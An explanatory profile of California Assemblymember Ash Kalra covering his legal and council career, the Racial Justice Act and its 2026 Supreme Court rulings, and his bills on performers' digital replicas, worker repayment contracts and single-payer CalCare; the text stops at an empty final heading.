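# Ash Kalra: from San Jose public defender to chair of the California Assembly Judiciary Committee

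## From the public defender's office to the State Assembly

Ash Kalra is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the state's 80-seat lower house. He represents the 25th district, which includes most of San Jose. He became the first Indian American to serve in the California Legislature when he took office in December 2016. Since November 2023 he has chaired the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which reviews bills on civil law, including liability, contracts, family law and civil rights. *Most California senators supported this ADA lawsuit bill. It died anyway* (Wolffe, 2026) still identified him as chair in July 2026. He has also represented the Assembly since February 2025 as a voting member of the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts (California Courts, *Ash Kalra*).

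Kalra's fifth two-year Assembly term runs to 7 December 2026, according to New India Abroad's *Darshana Patel and Ash Kalra advance to November election* (2026). In November he stood for a sixth against Himat Singh Bainiwal, a Republican. He had led Bainiwal in the June primary with 72.1% of the vote, 55,681 to 21,497, in the 9 June count on the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 25* (2026). State term limits would make a sixth term his last, and an October invitation from his local party, the Santa Clara County United Democratic Campaign's *AshToberfest 2026!* (2026), advertised the closing event of his "final State Assembly reelection campaign". Winning would not by itself keep him as Judiciary chair, because the Assembly Speaker appoints committee chairs and can change them when a new session opens.

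Before joining the State Assembly, Kalra spent 11 years as a deputy public defender, a county lawyer for people accused of crimes who cannot afford their own, and eight years on the San Jose City Council.

### How a bill passes, and how long a member may stay

Any member of either house can introduce a bill. That house's rules committee sends it to one or more policy committees, depending on its subject. Staff there publish a committee analysis, which may propose amendments, and the committee then hears testimony and votes. A bill that would cost the state money usually must also pass an appropriations committee. On the floor, an ordinary bill needs a majority of the whole membership (41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate). It then goes through the same stages in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can sign the bill,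 veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, though legislators almost never do.

A bill can therefore pass easily in one house and fail in the other. In 2026 Senator Roger Niello's proposal to give businesses more time to fix disability-access violations before facing a lawsuit had overwhelming support in the Senate but died without a hearing in the Assembly, Wolffe reported. Nine of the 36 bills that Kalra himself initiated in the session also failed, while 20 passed and seven were pending, according to *Ash Kalra*, a profile in CalMatters' legislative database.

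Term limits explain much of the timing of Kalra's career. San Jose limits council members to two consecutive four-year terms, so he could not have run for his council seat again in 2016, the year he moved to the Assembly. Under a rule that California voters approved in 2012, anyone first elected to the legislature after that date may serve a total of 12 years in one or both houses. Kalra will reach that limit in 2028.

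### Law school and the public defender's office

Kalra was born in Toronto in 1972 to parents from India, and the family moved to California in 1978, settling in South San Jose. The fullest account of how he became a lawyer and then a politician is *Ash Kalra* (2023), an oral history he gave that February to the Japanese American Museum of San Jose (JAMsj). He gave it 15 years after leaving the public defender's office, and it includes no clients, prosecutors or judges who might confirm or correct his account.

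Kalra first considered law in his high school's mock trial club. He studied communication at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then went to law school at Georgetown University in Washington, where he graduated in 1996. At Georgetown, he asked to join an experimental first-year section and was placed in it. Its students took a course called Democracy and Coercion instead of constitutional law, and read cases alongside critical race theory and the history of the period when the laws were passed. He guesses that 90% of his classmates in the section still went on to law firms.

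Two other experiences pushed him towards defence work. One was teaching law to high school students in Washington, first at a selective school and then in Anacostia, a poor neighbourhood with a lot of violence. The other was a summer internship in San Diego with a federal office that handled narcotics cases. He thought the attorneys there were ethical, but he became convinced he "couldn't do anything that would contribute to locking people up". When he asked Georgetown's career centre about public defender jobs, he says, the staff only gave him a directory of California offices. Despite having six-figure student loans, he worked without pay for nine months at the Santa Clara County public defender's office before it hired him.

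Kalra worked at the public defender's office from 1997 to 2008, when California's "three strikes" law was at its harshest. Under that law, a defendant with two earlier convictions for serious or violent felonies could face 25 years to life for any new felony, however minor. Residential burglary counted as a strike. Kalra recalls clients who faced life terms for possessing 0.15 grams of cocaine because of burglaries they had committed ten years earlier.

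A defence lawyer's main tool in such a case was the Romero motion, a request that the judge disregard earlier strikes when passing sentence. Lawyers supported it with a statement in mitigation, and Kalra says many of them filled in a template and filed seven to nine pages. He visited the client repeatedly, talked to the family, and wrote what amounted to a biography. His filings ran to 30 or 40 pages. He claims "a really good success rate" but gives no figures.

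Ash Kalra's *Biography*, on his official website, says he spent much of his time as a public defender in drug treatment court. There, the judge supervises a defendant's recovery instead of sending the defendant straight to jail or prison. Most of Kalra's clients in that court qualified under Proposition 36, which voters passed in 2000 to offer treatment to people convicted of non-violent drug possession. (California has since reused the number for two other sentencing measures.) The client pleaded guilty, left jail and entered a treatment programme, often as an outpatient. The client then took drug tests and returned to court every month or two, where the judge read a progress report from the programme.

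Public defenders in the county treated drug court as a rest after felony trial assignments, which lasted a year to a year and a half. But drug court also meant handling 30 or 40 cases in a sitting, and Kalra disliked how that speed affected the people involved. Clients would first meet their lawyer in court, and two weeks later he would tell them that pleading guilty would get them released. To avoid this, Kalra went to the jail on weekends and spent up to an hour with each client, going over the evidence, the right to a trial and what treatment would require. Most then chose treatment. He concedes that colleagues with children may not have had time for weekend visits.

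Kalra still calls being a public defender "the best job I've ever had". He says the work mainly made him reluctant to judge people. He told JAMsj that all his clients, whatever the charge, had some trauma behind them. He also says he saw first-hand how the system treats poor people and people of colour, and he traces his 2020 Racial Justice Act to those years. The law lets defendants challenge charges, convictions and sentences affected by racial bias.

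He also taught for much of this time. He taught a course on law and the Black community at San José State University and one on race and the law at Lincoln Law School, also in San Jose. Vote Smart, which publishes biographical records of American politicians, dates the Lincoln post from 1999 to 2010, so it continued after he left the public defender's office and into his first council term.

### Eight years in the council minority

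Kalra insists that he never planned to run for office, and he moved towards it slowly. He joined the city's Human Rights Commission in 2000 and learned how little power an advisory body has when the council ignored the commission's recommendation for a moratorium on police use of Tasers. He then sat on the Planning Commission for about two and a half years, partly to find out whether a councilmember's work would bore him, since much of it concerns land use. He also founded a neighbourhood association in the area where he lived.

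In 2008 he ran for the council in District 2, in South San Jose, against five others. The departing councilmember, Forrest Williams, backed Jackie Adams, a local school board member. Kalra ran his campaign from his garage and raised almost $30,000 in the first three weeks that city rules allowed fundraising, from donors limited to $250 each, while by his account Adams raised about $3,000. He led in June with 42.2%, short of the majority he needed to win outright, and beat Adams in November by 54.4% to 45.6%. He says Adams had withdrawn months earlier, too late to take her name off the ballot. If so, she still received 13,095 votes, which makes his win look less comfortable than he describes.

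He took office in January 2009 and says he was in the political minority for all eight years. The two mayors during that time, Chuck Reed and Sam Liccardo, were both Democrats, but Kalra considered Liccardo much more moderate than himself and Reed closer to a Republican. His disagreements with them were mostly about labour and were sharpest in 2012, over pensions and the minimum wage.

Reed's pension plan, Measure B, went to voters that June. It reduced retirement benefits for new city employees and required existing ones either to pay much more towards their pensions or to accept a cheaper plan. Reed argued that the city's retirement costs had more than tripled in a decade and that San Jose was cutting police and library services to meet them. On this view, leaving pensions alone meant fewer services for residents and more layoffs among the workers the unions represented. Kalra, who describes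 himself as the loudest voice against the measure, argued that it was anti-worker and unconstitutional. He also accuses its backers of choosing a June ballot because turnout would be low.

Voters sided heavily with Reed, but in 2013 a superior court judge struck down the requirement that existing employees contribute more, while upholding other parts of the measure. The city later settled with its unions, and voters approved a replacement in 2016. Kalra was therefore right about a central provision, but his objection did not answer Reed's point about the budget, which would have needed another source of money.

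Students and professors at San José State gathered support for a ballot initiative to raise the city's minimum wage, and in May 2012 the council had to either adopt the increase itself or leave it to the November ballot. Kalra moved to adopt it but lost by eight votes to three, with Reed, Liccardo and the vice mayor, Madison Nguyen, in the majority. Business opponents, including the local chamber of commerce, argued that a higher wage in one city would lead to job losses and send employers to neighbouring cities. In November the voters approved the increase, which raised San Jose's minimum wage from $8 to $10 an hour.

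The third dispute that year was over same-sex marriage. Reed had declined to sign a letter from American mayors supporting it, and Kalra says he was the only big-city mayor who declined. Kalra asked the council to call on Reed to sign or, failing that, to add the city's own name. A majority would not put the item on the agenda. Kalra tells this story, like the one about wages, as evidence that colleagues who called themselves progressive were hypocrites, and he names Liccardo and Nguyen. But the votes don't by themselves show hypocrisy, because a councilmember could want a higher minimum wage and still prefer that the public decide on it, or support same-sex marriage and see no use in a council fight with the mayor.

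Kalra still won re-election outright in June 2012, by 6,671 votes to 5,909, on the same ballot as Measure B. While on the council, he also chaired the Santa Clara Valley Transportation Authority and the Bay Area Air Quality Management District. He says this regional work helped draw him to Sacramento, because the state has a lot of influence over housing and transport.

### The 2016 Assembly race

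Term limits prevented Nora Campos, a Democrat, from running again in 2016, which left the safely Democratic 27th Assembly District seat open. Kalra told JAMsj that such seats often go to moderates, and that he ran because he wanted San Jose to have someone who would stand up for people who do not make large campaign donations. The district's demographics seemed unfavourable to him. He put Latinos at about 37% of its voters and South Asians at 1 or 2%, and San Jose also has a very large Vietnamese American population. The favourite was Nguyen, who had opposed him in the wage vote.

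| Candidate | Party | June primary | Share | November | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison Nguyen | Democrat | 27,453 | 34.3% | 63,048 | 46.8% |
| Ash Kalra | Democrat | 15,843 | 19.8% | 71,696 | 53.2% |
| Van Le | Republican | 11,726 | 14.7% | | |
| Andres Quintero | Democrat | 10,922 | 13.7% | | |
| Cong Thanh Do | Democrat | 4,869 | 6.1% | | |
| Darcie Green | Democrat | 4,769 | 6.0% | | |
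| Esau Herrera | Democrat | 4,342 | 5.4% | | |

Kalra reached the November ballot because of California's top-two primary, which voters adopted in 2010. The two candidates with the most primary votes advance to the general election, whatever their parties. Under the older system, each party chose one nominee. On these figures, Nguyen would have been the Democratic nominee and would have faced Le in a district where Democratic candidates had just taken 85% of the vote. Kalra's campaign would have ended in June, but under the top-two system he had five more months to campaign and a much larger electorate.

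Candidates who dropped out after June had won a total of 36,628 votes, and turnout rose by 54,820 in November. If Nguyen and Kalra each kept all their June supporters, Kalra won about 61% of the other 91,448 votes. Republicans and others with no candidate of their own in November could choose between the two Democrats, but the totals do not show how each group voted.

Reporters called the result an upset. Diya TV's *Ash Kalra becomes first ever Indian American California legislature* described Nguyen as the heavy favourite and reported that she began election night 130 votes ahead but trailed Kalra by nearly 4,000 the next day, with tens of thousands of ballots still uncounted. Kalra won by 8,648 votes.

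Labour was the clearest documented difference between the two. They had voted on opposite sides of the minimum wage motion in 2012, and Kalra's ties to the unions went back to his first year on the council. Vote Smart lists a "Rookie Legislator of the Year" award he received that year from the South Bay Labor Council, the local union federation.

No later race has been as close. He beat Republicans in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024 with between 68% and 76% of the vote. The last two wins were in the 25th District, after redistricting. Ballotpedia's *California State Assembly District 25* dates the new boundaries to December 2022. After eight years of being outvoted by fellow Democrats in San Jose, he joined a Democratic supermajority in the Assembly. By his own count, more than 50 of his bills had become law by February 2023.

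## The Racial Justice Act

One of those laws was the Racial Justice Act, which allows California courts to consider the kind of statistical evidence that the US Supreme Court had rejected in 1987. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, argued that race affected who was sentenced to death. He relied on a study of about 2,000 Georgia murder cases by Professor David Baldus. After accounting for non-racial explanations, Baldus found that killers of white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as killers of Black victims. Prosecutors had sought the death penalty in 70% of cases with a Black defendant and a white victim, 32% with a white defendant and a white victim, 19% with a white defendant and a Black victim, and 15% with a Black defendant and a Black victim.

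McCleskey lost 5–4. The majority held that he had to prove that the people who decided his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that a statewide pattern was not enough. Few defendants can prove this, since prosecutors and jurors rarely admit to a racial motive. When California legislators passed Kalra's bill, AB 2542, they wrote in its findings that such proof was "nearly impossible to establish", according to the California Court of Appeal's *Young v. Superior Court* (2022).

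Kalra traces the Act to his years as a public defender. His official biography says he wrote it "to confront racism and systemic bias in our systems of justice".

### What a defendant must prove

The governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2542* (2020) on 30 September 2020. Its 18 sponsors were all Democrats. It added section 745 to the Penal Code from January 2021. The section bars the state from seeking or obtaining a conviction or sentence on the basis of race, ethnicity or national origin. A defendant can prove a violation in any of four ways, which the table summarises from the current text in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1071* (2025). The table uses "race" to mean race, ethnicity or national origin.

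| Type of violation | What the defendant must show |
|---|---|
| Bias by someone in the case | A judge, lawyer, police officer, expert witness or juror showed bias against the defendant because of race |
| Bias in court | During the trial, one of these people used racially discriminatory language about the defendant or otherwise showed bias, even unintentionally |
| Unequal charges or convictions | The defendant faced a more serious charge or conviction than similarly situated people of other races who had acted similarly, and the county's prosecutors did this more often to people of the defendant's race |
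| Unequal sentences | The defendant received a harsher sentence than similarly situated people convicted of the same offence, and such sentences were more common in that county for people of the defendant's race, or for crimes against victims of a particular race |

The last part of the table covers the pattern that Baldus found in Georgia, where the victim's race mattered most.

The defendant must show that a violation more likely than not occurred, but does not have to prove intent. The Office of the State Public Defender (2024) explains that the Act's goal is fair treatment, not blame or punishment for unintentional bias.

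To get a hearing, the defendant must make a "prima facie showing" by producing facts that, if true, make a violation substantially likely. That requires more than a possibility, but the violation doesn't have to be more likely than not. At the hearing, both sides can present statistics, experts and other witnesses.

In a case about unequal charges, prosecutors can respond with race-neutral reasons for the difference. For example, police in a hypothetical county arrest 200 Black and 300 white people over five years, all with similar amounts of the same drug. Prosecutors can charge each person with simple possession or the more serious offence of possession for sale.

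| Hypothetical defendants | Black people charged with sale | White people charged with sale |
|---|---|---|
| With an earlier drug conviction | 84 of 120 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Without one | 36 of 80 (45%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| All | 120 of 200 (60%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |

Overall, prosecutors charged Black people with sale twice as often. The gap disappears among people with earlier convictions, but among people without one, prosecutors still charged Black defendants with sale more than twice as often. Prosecutors therefore couldn't explain the whole gap by answering that more of the Black defendants had records. A Black defendant with no record would have a strong claim, especially if he could point to white defendants who did the same thing and faced only a possession charge. One with a record would have a harder time. He could argue that biased policing had produced the earlier conviction,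 and the judge would have to consider any evidence of this.

Under the Act, the remedy depends on when the court finds the violation. Before judgment, the judge can declare a mistrial, bring in a new jury, reduce charges or dismiss allegations that would lengthen the sentence. After judgment, the court must vacate a conviction obtained in violation of section 745 and order new proceedings. If the only violation was an unequal charge, the court can instead reduce the conviction to a lesser offence. If bias affected only the sentence, the court must impose a new one no harsher than the original. A defendant who proves any violation is no longer eligible for the death penalty.

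### Getting the data from prosecutors

The figures in the hypothetical table would come mostly from the district attorney's files. A defendant can ask the court to order disclosure of these records but must show "good cause", a term the Act does not define.

Clemon Young Jr. tested the act in Solano County, where prosecutors had charged him with possessing Ecstasy for sale after a traffic stop. He said the stop looked like racial profiling and cited statewide figures showing that police search Black drivers more often. He asked for records from five years of comparable cases, including police reports and criminal histories. The district attorney replied that how police treat Black drivers in general has no bearing on a prosecutor's decision to charge one man. The trial judge refused the request and said he would welcome guidance from a higher court.

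Kalra filed a brief supporting Young. In May 2022 the Court of Appeal ruled that a defendant needs only a plausible case, based on specific facts, that a violation "could or might have occurred". The judge must then weigh the request for records against privacy, delay and the burden on prosecutors. The court told the trial judge to reconsider Young's request but did not order the records released.

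Even this low threshold left defendants with a circular problem. A trial judge in San Mateo County thought a defendant's statistics lacked context and refused him the records, but admitted he didn't know how anyone could make a prima facie case without those records (quoted in California Court of Appeal, 2025). The Prison Law Office (2024) likewise told prisoners that county data was "often difficult to obtain" and referred their families to records that the American Civil Liberties Union had collected from district attorneys.

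Two 2024 appeal rulings dealt with what a defendant's evidence has to show. In *Mosby v. Superior Court*, a Black defendant challenged the Riverside County district attorney's decision to seek the death penalty against him. The court held that he needed both statistics and examples of similar defendants of other races whom prosecutors had treated more leniently, and found that he had supplied enough of both for a hearing. In *Bonds v. Superior Court*, a San Diego judge had rejected a claim about a traffic stop after considering whether the officer was deliberately biased. The appeal court ordered a new hearing because the act also covers unconscious bias.

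### Reopening old convictions

The 2020 Act was largely limited to new cases. People sentenced before 2021 could not use it in a habeas corpus petition, the usual way for a prisoner to challenge a conviction after the ordinary appeals are over. Kalra's AB 256, which passed in 2022, opened the Act to them in stages:

- from 1 January 2023, people under a death sentence and people whose convictions could affect their immigration status
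- from 1 January 2024, people serving a felony sentence in prison or county jail
- from 1 January 2025, people whose felony convictions became final in 2015 or later
- from 1 January 2026, everyone else with a felony conviction, however old

AB 256 also made it easier to prove a disparity. The original act required statistical evidence or aggregate data, but courts can now consider other evidence too, and a difference does not have to be statistically significant. In return, legislators let prosecutors preserve a judgment from before 2021 if they prove beyond a reasonable doubt that biased conduct or language did not contribute to it. This defence does not apply to claims about unequal charges or sentences.

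A further Kalra bill, AB 1118, let defendants raise the Act on direct appeal from 2024 if the trial record itself shows the violation.

By 2025 Kalra and his allies believed that judges were undermining the law. His AB 1071 opens with findings that courts had denied claimants lawyers "far more than they have appointed counsel" and had rejected claims for lacking the data that claimants were requesting. The bill lets people request evidence while still preparing a petition. It also requires courts to appoint a lawyer for anyone who cannot afford one and makes a plausible allegation. Before judgment, judges can now order any remedy that other laws do not prohibit.

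The findings also say that statistics should be enough for a prima facie case and may be enough to prove a violation. They cite a concurring opinion in *Mosby*, where the majority had required more than statistics. This passage states legislative intent but is not part of section 745, which still requires a comparison with similarly situated people.

The California District Attorneys Association and the Riverside County district attorney opposed AB 1071, according to the California Senate committee analysis *AB 1071*. In the final Assembly vote, the bill received 42 votes to 21, one more than it needed to pass, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1071* (2025). The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

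### The California Supreme Court's 2026 rulings

On 1 June 2026 the California Supreme Court interpreted the Act for the first time, in four death penalty appeals. The opinions ran to 604 pages (Ettinger, 2026, *Three of five death sentences affirmed as justices clash*). All four disputes over the Act concerned what people had said at trial, so the court did not settle how much a defendant can prove with statistics.

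Only Anthony Bankston won under the Act. A jury had convicted him of two 1991 murders in Los Angeles County. While asking for a death sentence, the prosecutor told jurors a story about a Bengal tiger that looks lethargic in a zoo but shows its claws and fangs in the jungle. She meant that they should not judge Bankston, who is Black, by his calm behaviour in court. She also repeatedly called him a "thug".

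The California Supreme Court had accepted versions of this story in 1991, 2010 and twice in 2018. In 1991 it wrote that comparing a vicious murderer to a wild animal "does not invoke racial overtones". But the legislators who passed AB 2542 had singled the story out in their findings. In *People v. Bankston* (2026), Justice Leondra Kruger wrote for the majority that prosecutors should stop telling it, whatever their intent. The court reversed the death sentence but left Bankston's murder convictions in place. The attorney general had already conceded the violation. According to CalMatters (2026), this was the first death sentence the court had overturned under the Act.

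Kruger's test is whether an objective observer, given the context, would hear an appeal to racial bias. The Act's definition of discriminatory language includes comparing a defendant to an animal, but she read this as covering only comparisons that carry a racial message, so calling someone an "eager beaver" would not count. She also rejected Bankston's complaints about the phrase "hardcore gang member", the prosecutor's use of Bankston's poetry and a police expert's description of "Black gangs". She reasoned that the gang evidence helped explain his motive, but warned trial judges that such testimony can turn into stereotyping.

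The other defendants' claims under the Act failed:

- In *People v. Demolle*, five justices found nothing racial in a prosecutor's description of a Black defendant as a "wolf in sheep's clothing". Two justices would have reversed his death sentence.
- In *People v. Barrera*, the majority held that any violations were harmless given the evidence that the defendant had tortured and murdered his two young children.
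- In *People v. Chhuon*, the defendant kept his death sentence by one vote. Three justices thought that the prosecutor had used stereotypes about Cambodian culture and religion against him. His co-defendant won a new trial for an unrelated reason.

### Objections and replies

The *Bankston* and *Barrera* rulings depended on whether a court must reverse a judgment even when the biased language probably made no difference, a question prosecutors had pressed for years. In a brief in *Barrera*, the California District Attorneys Association (2025) argued that the legislature has no power to require reversal in such cases. Under a rule that voters added to the state constitution in 1911, courts can overturn a judgment for a trial error only if it caused a "miscarriage of justice". The association also argued that if the Act's remedies were unconstitutional, the whole Act should probably be struck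 down, because legislators would not have passed it without them.

Supporters reply that racism in a trial is itself a miscarriage of justice. The findings in AB 1071 say that racial bias is "never minor or harmless", and a Court of Appeal panel had taken a similar view in *People v. Simmons* (2023). The prosecutor in that case had invited jurors to disbelieve the defendant because of his racial and ethnic appearance.

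Kruger took a middle position. For trials that ended before 2021, prosecutors can preserve the judgment by proving beyond a reasonable doubt that biased language was harmless. She did not decide what rule applies to later trials. The harmlessness rule spares courts from retrying a strong case over one passing remark. But it also makes biased language least likely to have consequences when the crime is most horrific, as in *Barrera*, which is when prosecutors are most likely to seek the death penalty.

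Critics also object to reopening old cases at all. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation's *People v. Chhuon* (2026) criticises the Act for treating as errors things that were "perfectly legal at the time of the trial". In *Justices clarify and narrow path for Racial Justice Act claims* (2026), the foundation's legal director, Kent Scheidegger, told the Daily Journal that criminals would still use the law to get less punishment than they deserve over issues unrelated to race. Christina Spaulding, the chief deputy state public defender, answered that legislators had clearly meant the Act to cover pending death penalty appeals. She added that everyone sentenced to death in California in 2025 was a person of colour, for the fourth year in a row. That figure alone does not show how prosecutors treated white defendants accused of similar murders, which is the comparison the Act requires.

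In their brief, the district attorneys call litigation under the Act "fact intensive and costly" and cite a Senate analysis that predicted a heavy burden on courts, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Part of the workload comes from uncertainty about what the law means. As early as May 2021, a legal guide hosted by Santa Clara County (2021) aimed to interpret parts of the Act that it called "vague, ambiguous, undefined, or novel". Supporters blame judges for much of the difficulty. The League of Women Voters' *Strengthen the Racial Justice Act* (2025) argued that inconsistent rulings had created unnecessary barriers for claimants and that AB 1071 would help remove them.

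The scale of the Act's effect is hard to judge. The Daily Journal reported that the Act had forced courts to re-evaluate "thousands of past convictions", but did not report how many people had filed claims or how many had won.

The Act's ban on death sentences after a violation may also be vulnerable to legal challenge. In a 1978 initiative, voters set the rules on who can face the death penalty, and prosecutors argue that the legislature cannot change those rules without another vote. AB 1071 made the ban a separate provision and called it "categorical". Kruger wrote that reading the ban to prevent prosecutors from seeking death again at a retrial would raise serious constitutional concerns.

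A broader challenge could make that dispute irrelevant. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he would not defend California's death penalty in court because racial bias makes it unconstitutional, and a ruling could end it statewide, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Bonta says California's death penalty is unconstitutional, won't defend it*. The rest of Kalra's Act would still apply to the far larger number of people whose cases never involved a death sentence.

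## Bills on work, health care and housing

Outside criminal justice, much of Kalra's legislation reflects his alliance with unions. He chaired the Assembly Labor and Employment Committee before he moved to Judiciary, and unions sponsored his bills on performers' contracts, debts to employers and single-payer health care. (In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside organisation that proposes it and campaigns for it.) The bills on performers' contracts and debts to employers became law after he narrowed them to meet business objections. His plan for single-payer health care has failed three times.

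### Performers' digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real person's voice or appearance, used as if that person had performed. Studios once used replicas mainly for tasks like finishing a film after an actor had died, but the technology can now produce entirely new performances. Fear of this helped cause the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The agreement that ended the strike by SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, limited the use of replicas but did not protect non-union performers or video game voice actors.

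Some performers had also signed away these rights before they knew what the technology could do. One contract, which Kalra's office gave legislators as an example, allowed the use of a performer's "actual or simulated" voice and likeness "throughout the universe and in perpetuity" for no extra pay (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2602*, 2024).

Kalra first put his proposal into a 2023 bill, AB 459. In February 2024 the Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2024) announced that he had reintroduced it as AB 2602. The resulting law, the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, makes a contract term unenforceable if it meets all three of these conditions:

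- The term allows a replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a signed document, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

A vague term can remain enforceable if the use fits both the contract and "the fundamental character" of the original recording. The law covers only new performances recorded on or after 1 January 2025, but the contract can be older.

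Suppose a non-union actor without a lawyer signs a contract for ten days' work on a thriller, and the contract includes the "throughout the universe" clause. Two years later the studio makes a sequel and generates her scenes by computer instead of hiring her. The studio cannot rely on the clause, because the replica replaces work she would have done, the clause does not describe the sequel, and nobody represented her. The rest of her contract stands. If the studio had only used the replica to repair a muffled line in the first film, the exception would probably have applied.

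The law protects performers less than its supporters suggested. *Assemblymember Kalra’s AB 2602 to Protect Performers from Digital AI Replicas Signed* (2024), from Kalra's office, said the law ensures that performers give informed consent and have a lawyer or union representative. But a term is unenforceable only if it fails all of the law's tests, so the studio could have enforced a clause that described the sequel even if the actor had no lawyer. It could also have enforced the vague clause if her lawyer had negotiated it and the commercial terms were clear. Section 927 sets no penalty, so an actor seeking damages would have to sue under some other law.

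SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill with the California Labor Federation. The union argued that performers need control over their "digital self" to keep making a living. The federation wanted to extend the same idea to other industries where employers use technology to exploit workers' skills.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, opposed the first version, arguing that Kalra was legislating on a matter for collective bargaining and overriding the deal studios had just reached with the union. Kalra responded by borrowing language from that deal. His original text required a contract to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses" of a replica, while the amended text required only a reasonably specific description. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to applying the bill to past performances, so he limited it to new ones.

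The Assembly passed the bill 62–0. By July 2024 the Recording Industry Association of America supported it and no opponents had written in, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024). The governor signed it that September.

Kalra had addressed automation a year earlier in AB 96, a bill on autonomous vehicles in public transport. According to his official biography, the bill was meant to ensure that transit workers have a say when the technology is introduced.

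### Contracts that charge workers for leaving

California law has long stopped employers from barring workers from joining a competitor. Some employers instead use "stay-or-pay" contracts, which make workers who leave early owe them money, often for training. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 692* (2025) cites an NBC News report about Jacqui Rum, a nurse who quit a hospital in Thousand Oaks 13 months into a two-year contract. She blamed a heavy workload and short staffing. A collection agency then sent her seven letters demanding $2,000 for training.

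In a 2022 survey by National Nurses United, almost 40% of nurses who had started work in the previous decade had been subject to such an agreement. The union was not a neutral source, as it later co-sponsored Kalra's bill. But the state attorney general had also warned that these debts were spreading in health care, trucking, aviation and retail.

Kalra had dealt with part of the problem in 2020, with a law that made employers pay for the training they require of workers in direct patient care. AB 692 covers workers in general. For contracts made from 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) bans terms that make a worker repay a debt because the job has ended, that restart debt collection for that reason, or that charge a fee for leaving. It does not matter whether the worker quits or the employer ends the job. There are five exceptions:

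- government programmes that repay or forgive loans
- tuition for a degree that the job does not require and that the worker could use elsewhere
- state-approved apprenticeships
- signing bonuses and similar payments at the start of a job
- leases, loans and purchases involving a home

The tuition and bonus exceptions come with conditions. Suppose a worker receives a $12,000 signing bonus for promising to stay two years, the longest period the law allows. If she quits after 18 months, she owes $3,000 because a quarter of the period remains, and the employer cannot charge interest. If the employer lays her off, she owes nothing. The employer must also put the repayment terms in a separate agreement, give her at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and let her choose to receive the bonus at the end of the two years rather than upfront.

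A worker can sue over a banned contract term for actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. An employer that tried to collect $2,000 from a nurse under a new contract like Rum's could therefore lose more than it sought.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a large opposing coalition that included hospitals, restaurants and county governments. The coalition argued that employers offer bonuses and pay for degrees because they expect workers to stay, and that it makes no sense to give someone a signing bonus "only to have them quit two weeks later". It said employers would stop offering the money if they could not recover it, and that existing law already prevented them from charging for required training.

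Kalra added the bonus exception while the bill was in the Senate. An early draft required the worker to have an independent lawyer, but the final law requires only notice of the right to consult one. He also removed independent contractors from the bill's list of workers, although its general definition still covers anyone allowed to work "for or on behalf of an employer". The Assembly had passed an earlier version 47–21, and the governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

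These changes address the coalition's example of a new hire who disappears. They do less for an employer that pays for expensive training in a worker's current job, because the employer now bears the whole loss if the worker leaves. Such employers might train fewer people. They might also try to keep workers by improving pay and conditions, as the bill's supporters want.

### CalCare and its cost

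CalCare is Kalra's proposal for single-payer health care, in which one public programme would pay for every Californian's care. His first version, AB 1400 of 2021, covered all residents regardless of immigration status. They would pay no premiums, and no charges for hospital care, doctors, dentistry, prescription drugs, mental health treatment or long-term care. Private insurers could not sell coverage for anything CalCare offered. Hospitals would receive a fixed budget, and doctors a salary or a fee for each service.

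The money would come from two places. California would ask the federal government to redirect what it already spends on Californians through programmes such as Medicare, which mainly covers older people, and Medi-Cal, which covers people on low incomes. The rest would come from new taxes in a separate constitutional amendment, ACA 11, which Kalra introduced in January 2022:

- a 2.3% tax on business receipts above $2 million
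- a payroll tax of 1% on the part of each worker's pay above $49,900, plus 1.25% of all payroll for employers with 50 or more workers
- higher income tax for individuals earning more than roughly $150,000

The Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO 2022), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated what AB 1400 would have cost in 2022 if it had been fully running. The California Health Benefits Review Program (CHBRP), based at the University of California, Berkeley, did the same for AB 1900, a 2026 version of the bill, in *Analysis of California Assembly Bill 1900 Guaranteed Health Care for All* (2026).

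| | AB 1400, in 2022 | AB 1900, in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Health spending under the existing system | $485 billion | $717.5 billion |
| Spending under CalCare | $494–552 billion | $731.4 billion |
| Increase | $9–67 billion (2–14%) | $13.9 billion (2%) |
| Funding gap | $70–193 billion, even with ACA 11's taxes | Not estimated, because the bill proposed no taxes |

CalCare's price looks very high because it includes nearly everything Californians already spend on health care. In 2022 that included $208 billion of private spending, mostly on costs such as premiums and medical bills. The state would take over this spending. By the LAO's figures, public spending would have had to rise by $217 billion to $275 billion a year to replace the private spending and cover CalCare's extra costs.

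The Legislative Analyst's Office expected people to use more care if it were free, adding $40–47 billion in costs. Ending managed care, the system in which insurers run most Californians' coverage, would save about $40 billion in administration and profit, but losing insurers' limits on the use of care would add back $17 billion. The office called the uncertainty "extraordinary" and said the true cost could fall outside its range by tens of billions of dollars.

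Kalra says single-payer would cost less than the current system. The Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra's *Assemblymember Ash Kalra Releases Statement on CalCare* (2024) cites a state commission's estimate that single-payer would save $32–213 billion over ten years. The Legislative Analyst's Office looked at a single year and did not project how CalCare would affect cost growth, so its estimate and the commission's could both be right. The California Health Benefits Review Program also expects long-term care to raise costs at first, but says savings could follow. Without long-term care, it projects immediate savings of 3–4%. Kalra's claim therefore depends on the state keeping prices and administrative costs down for years after the change.

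### Why CalCare never reached a vote

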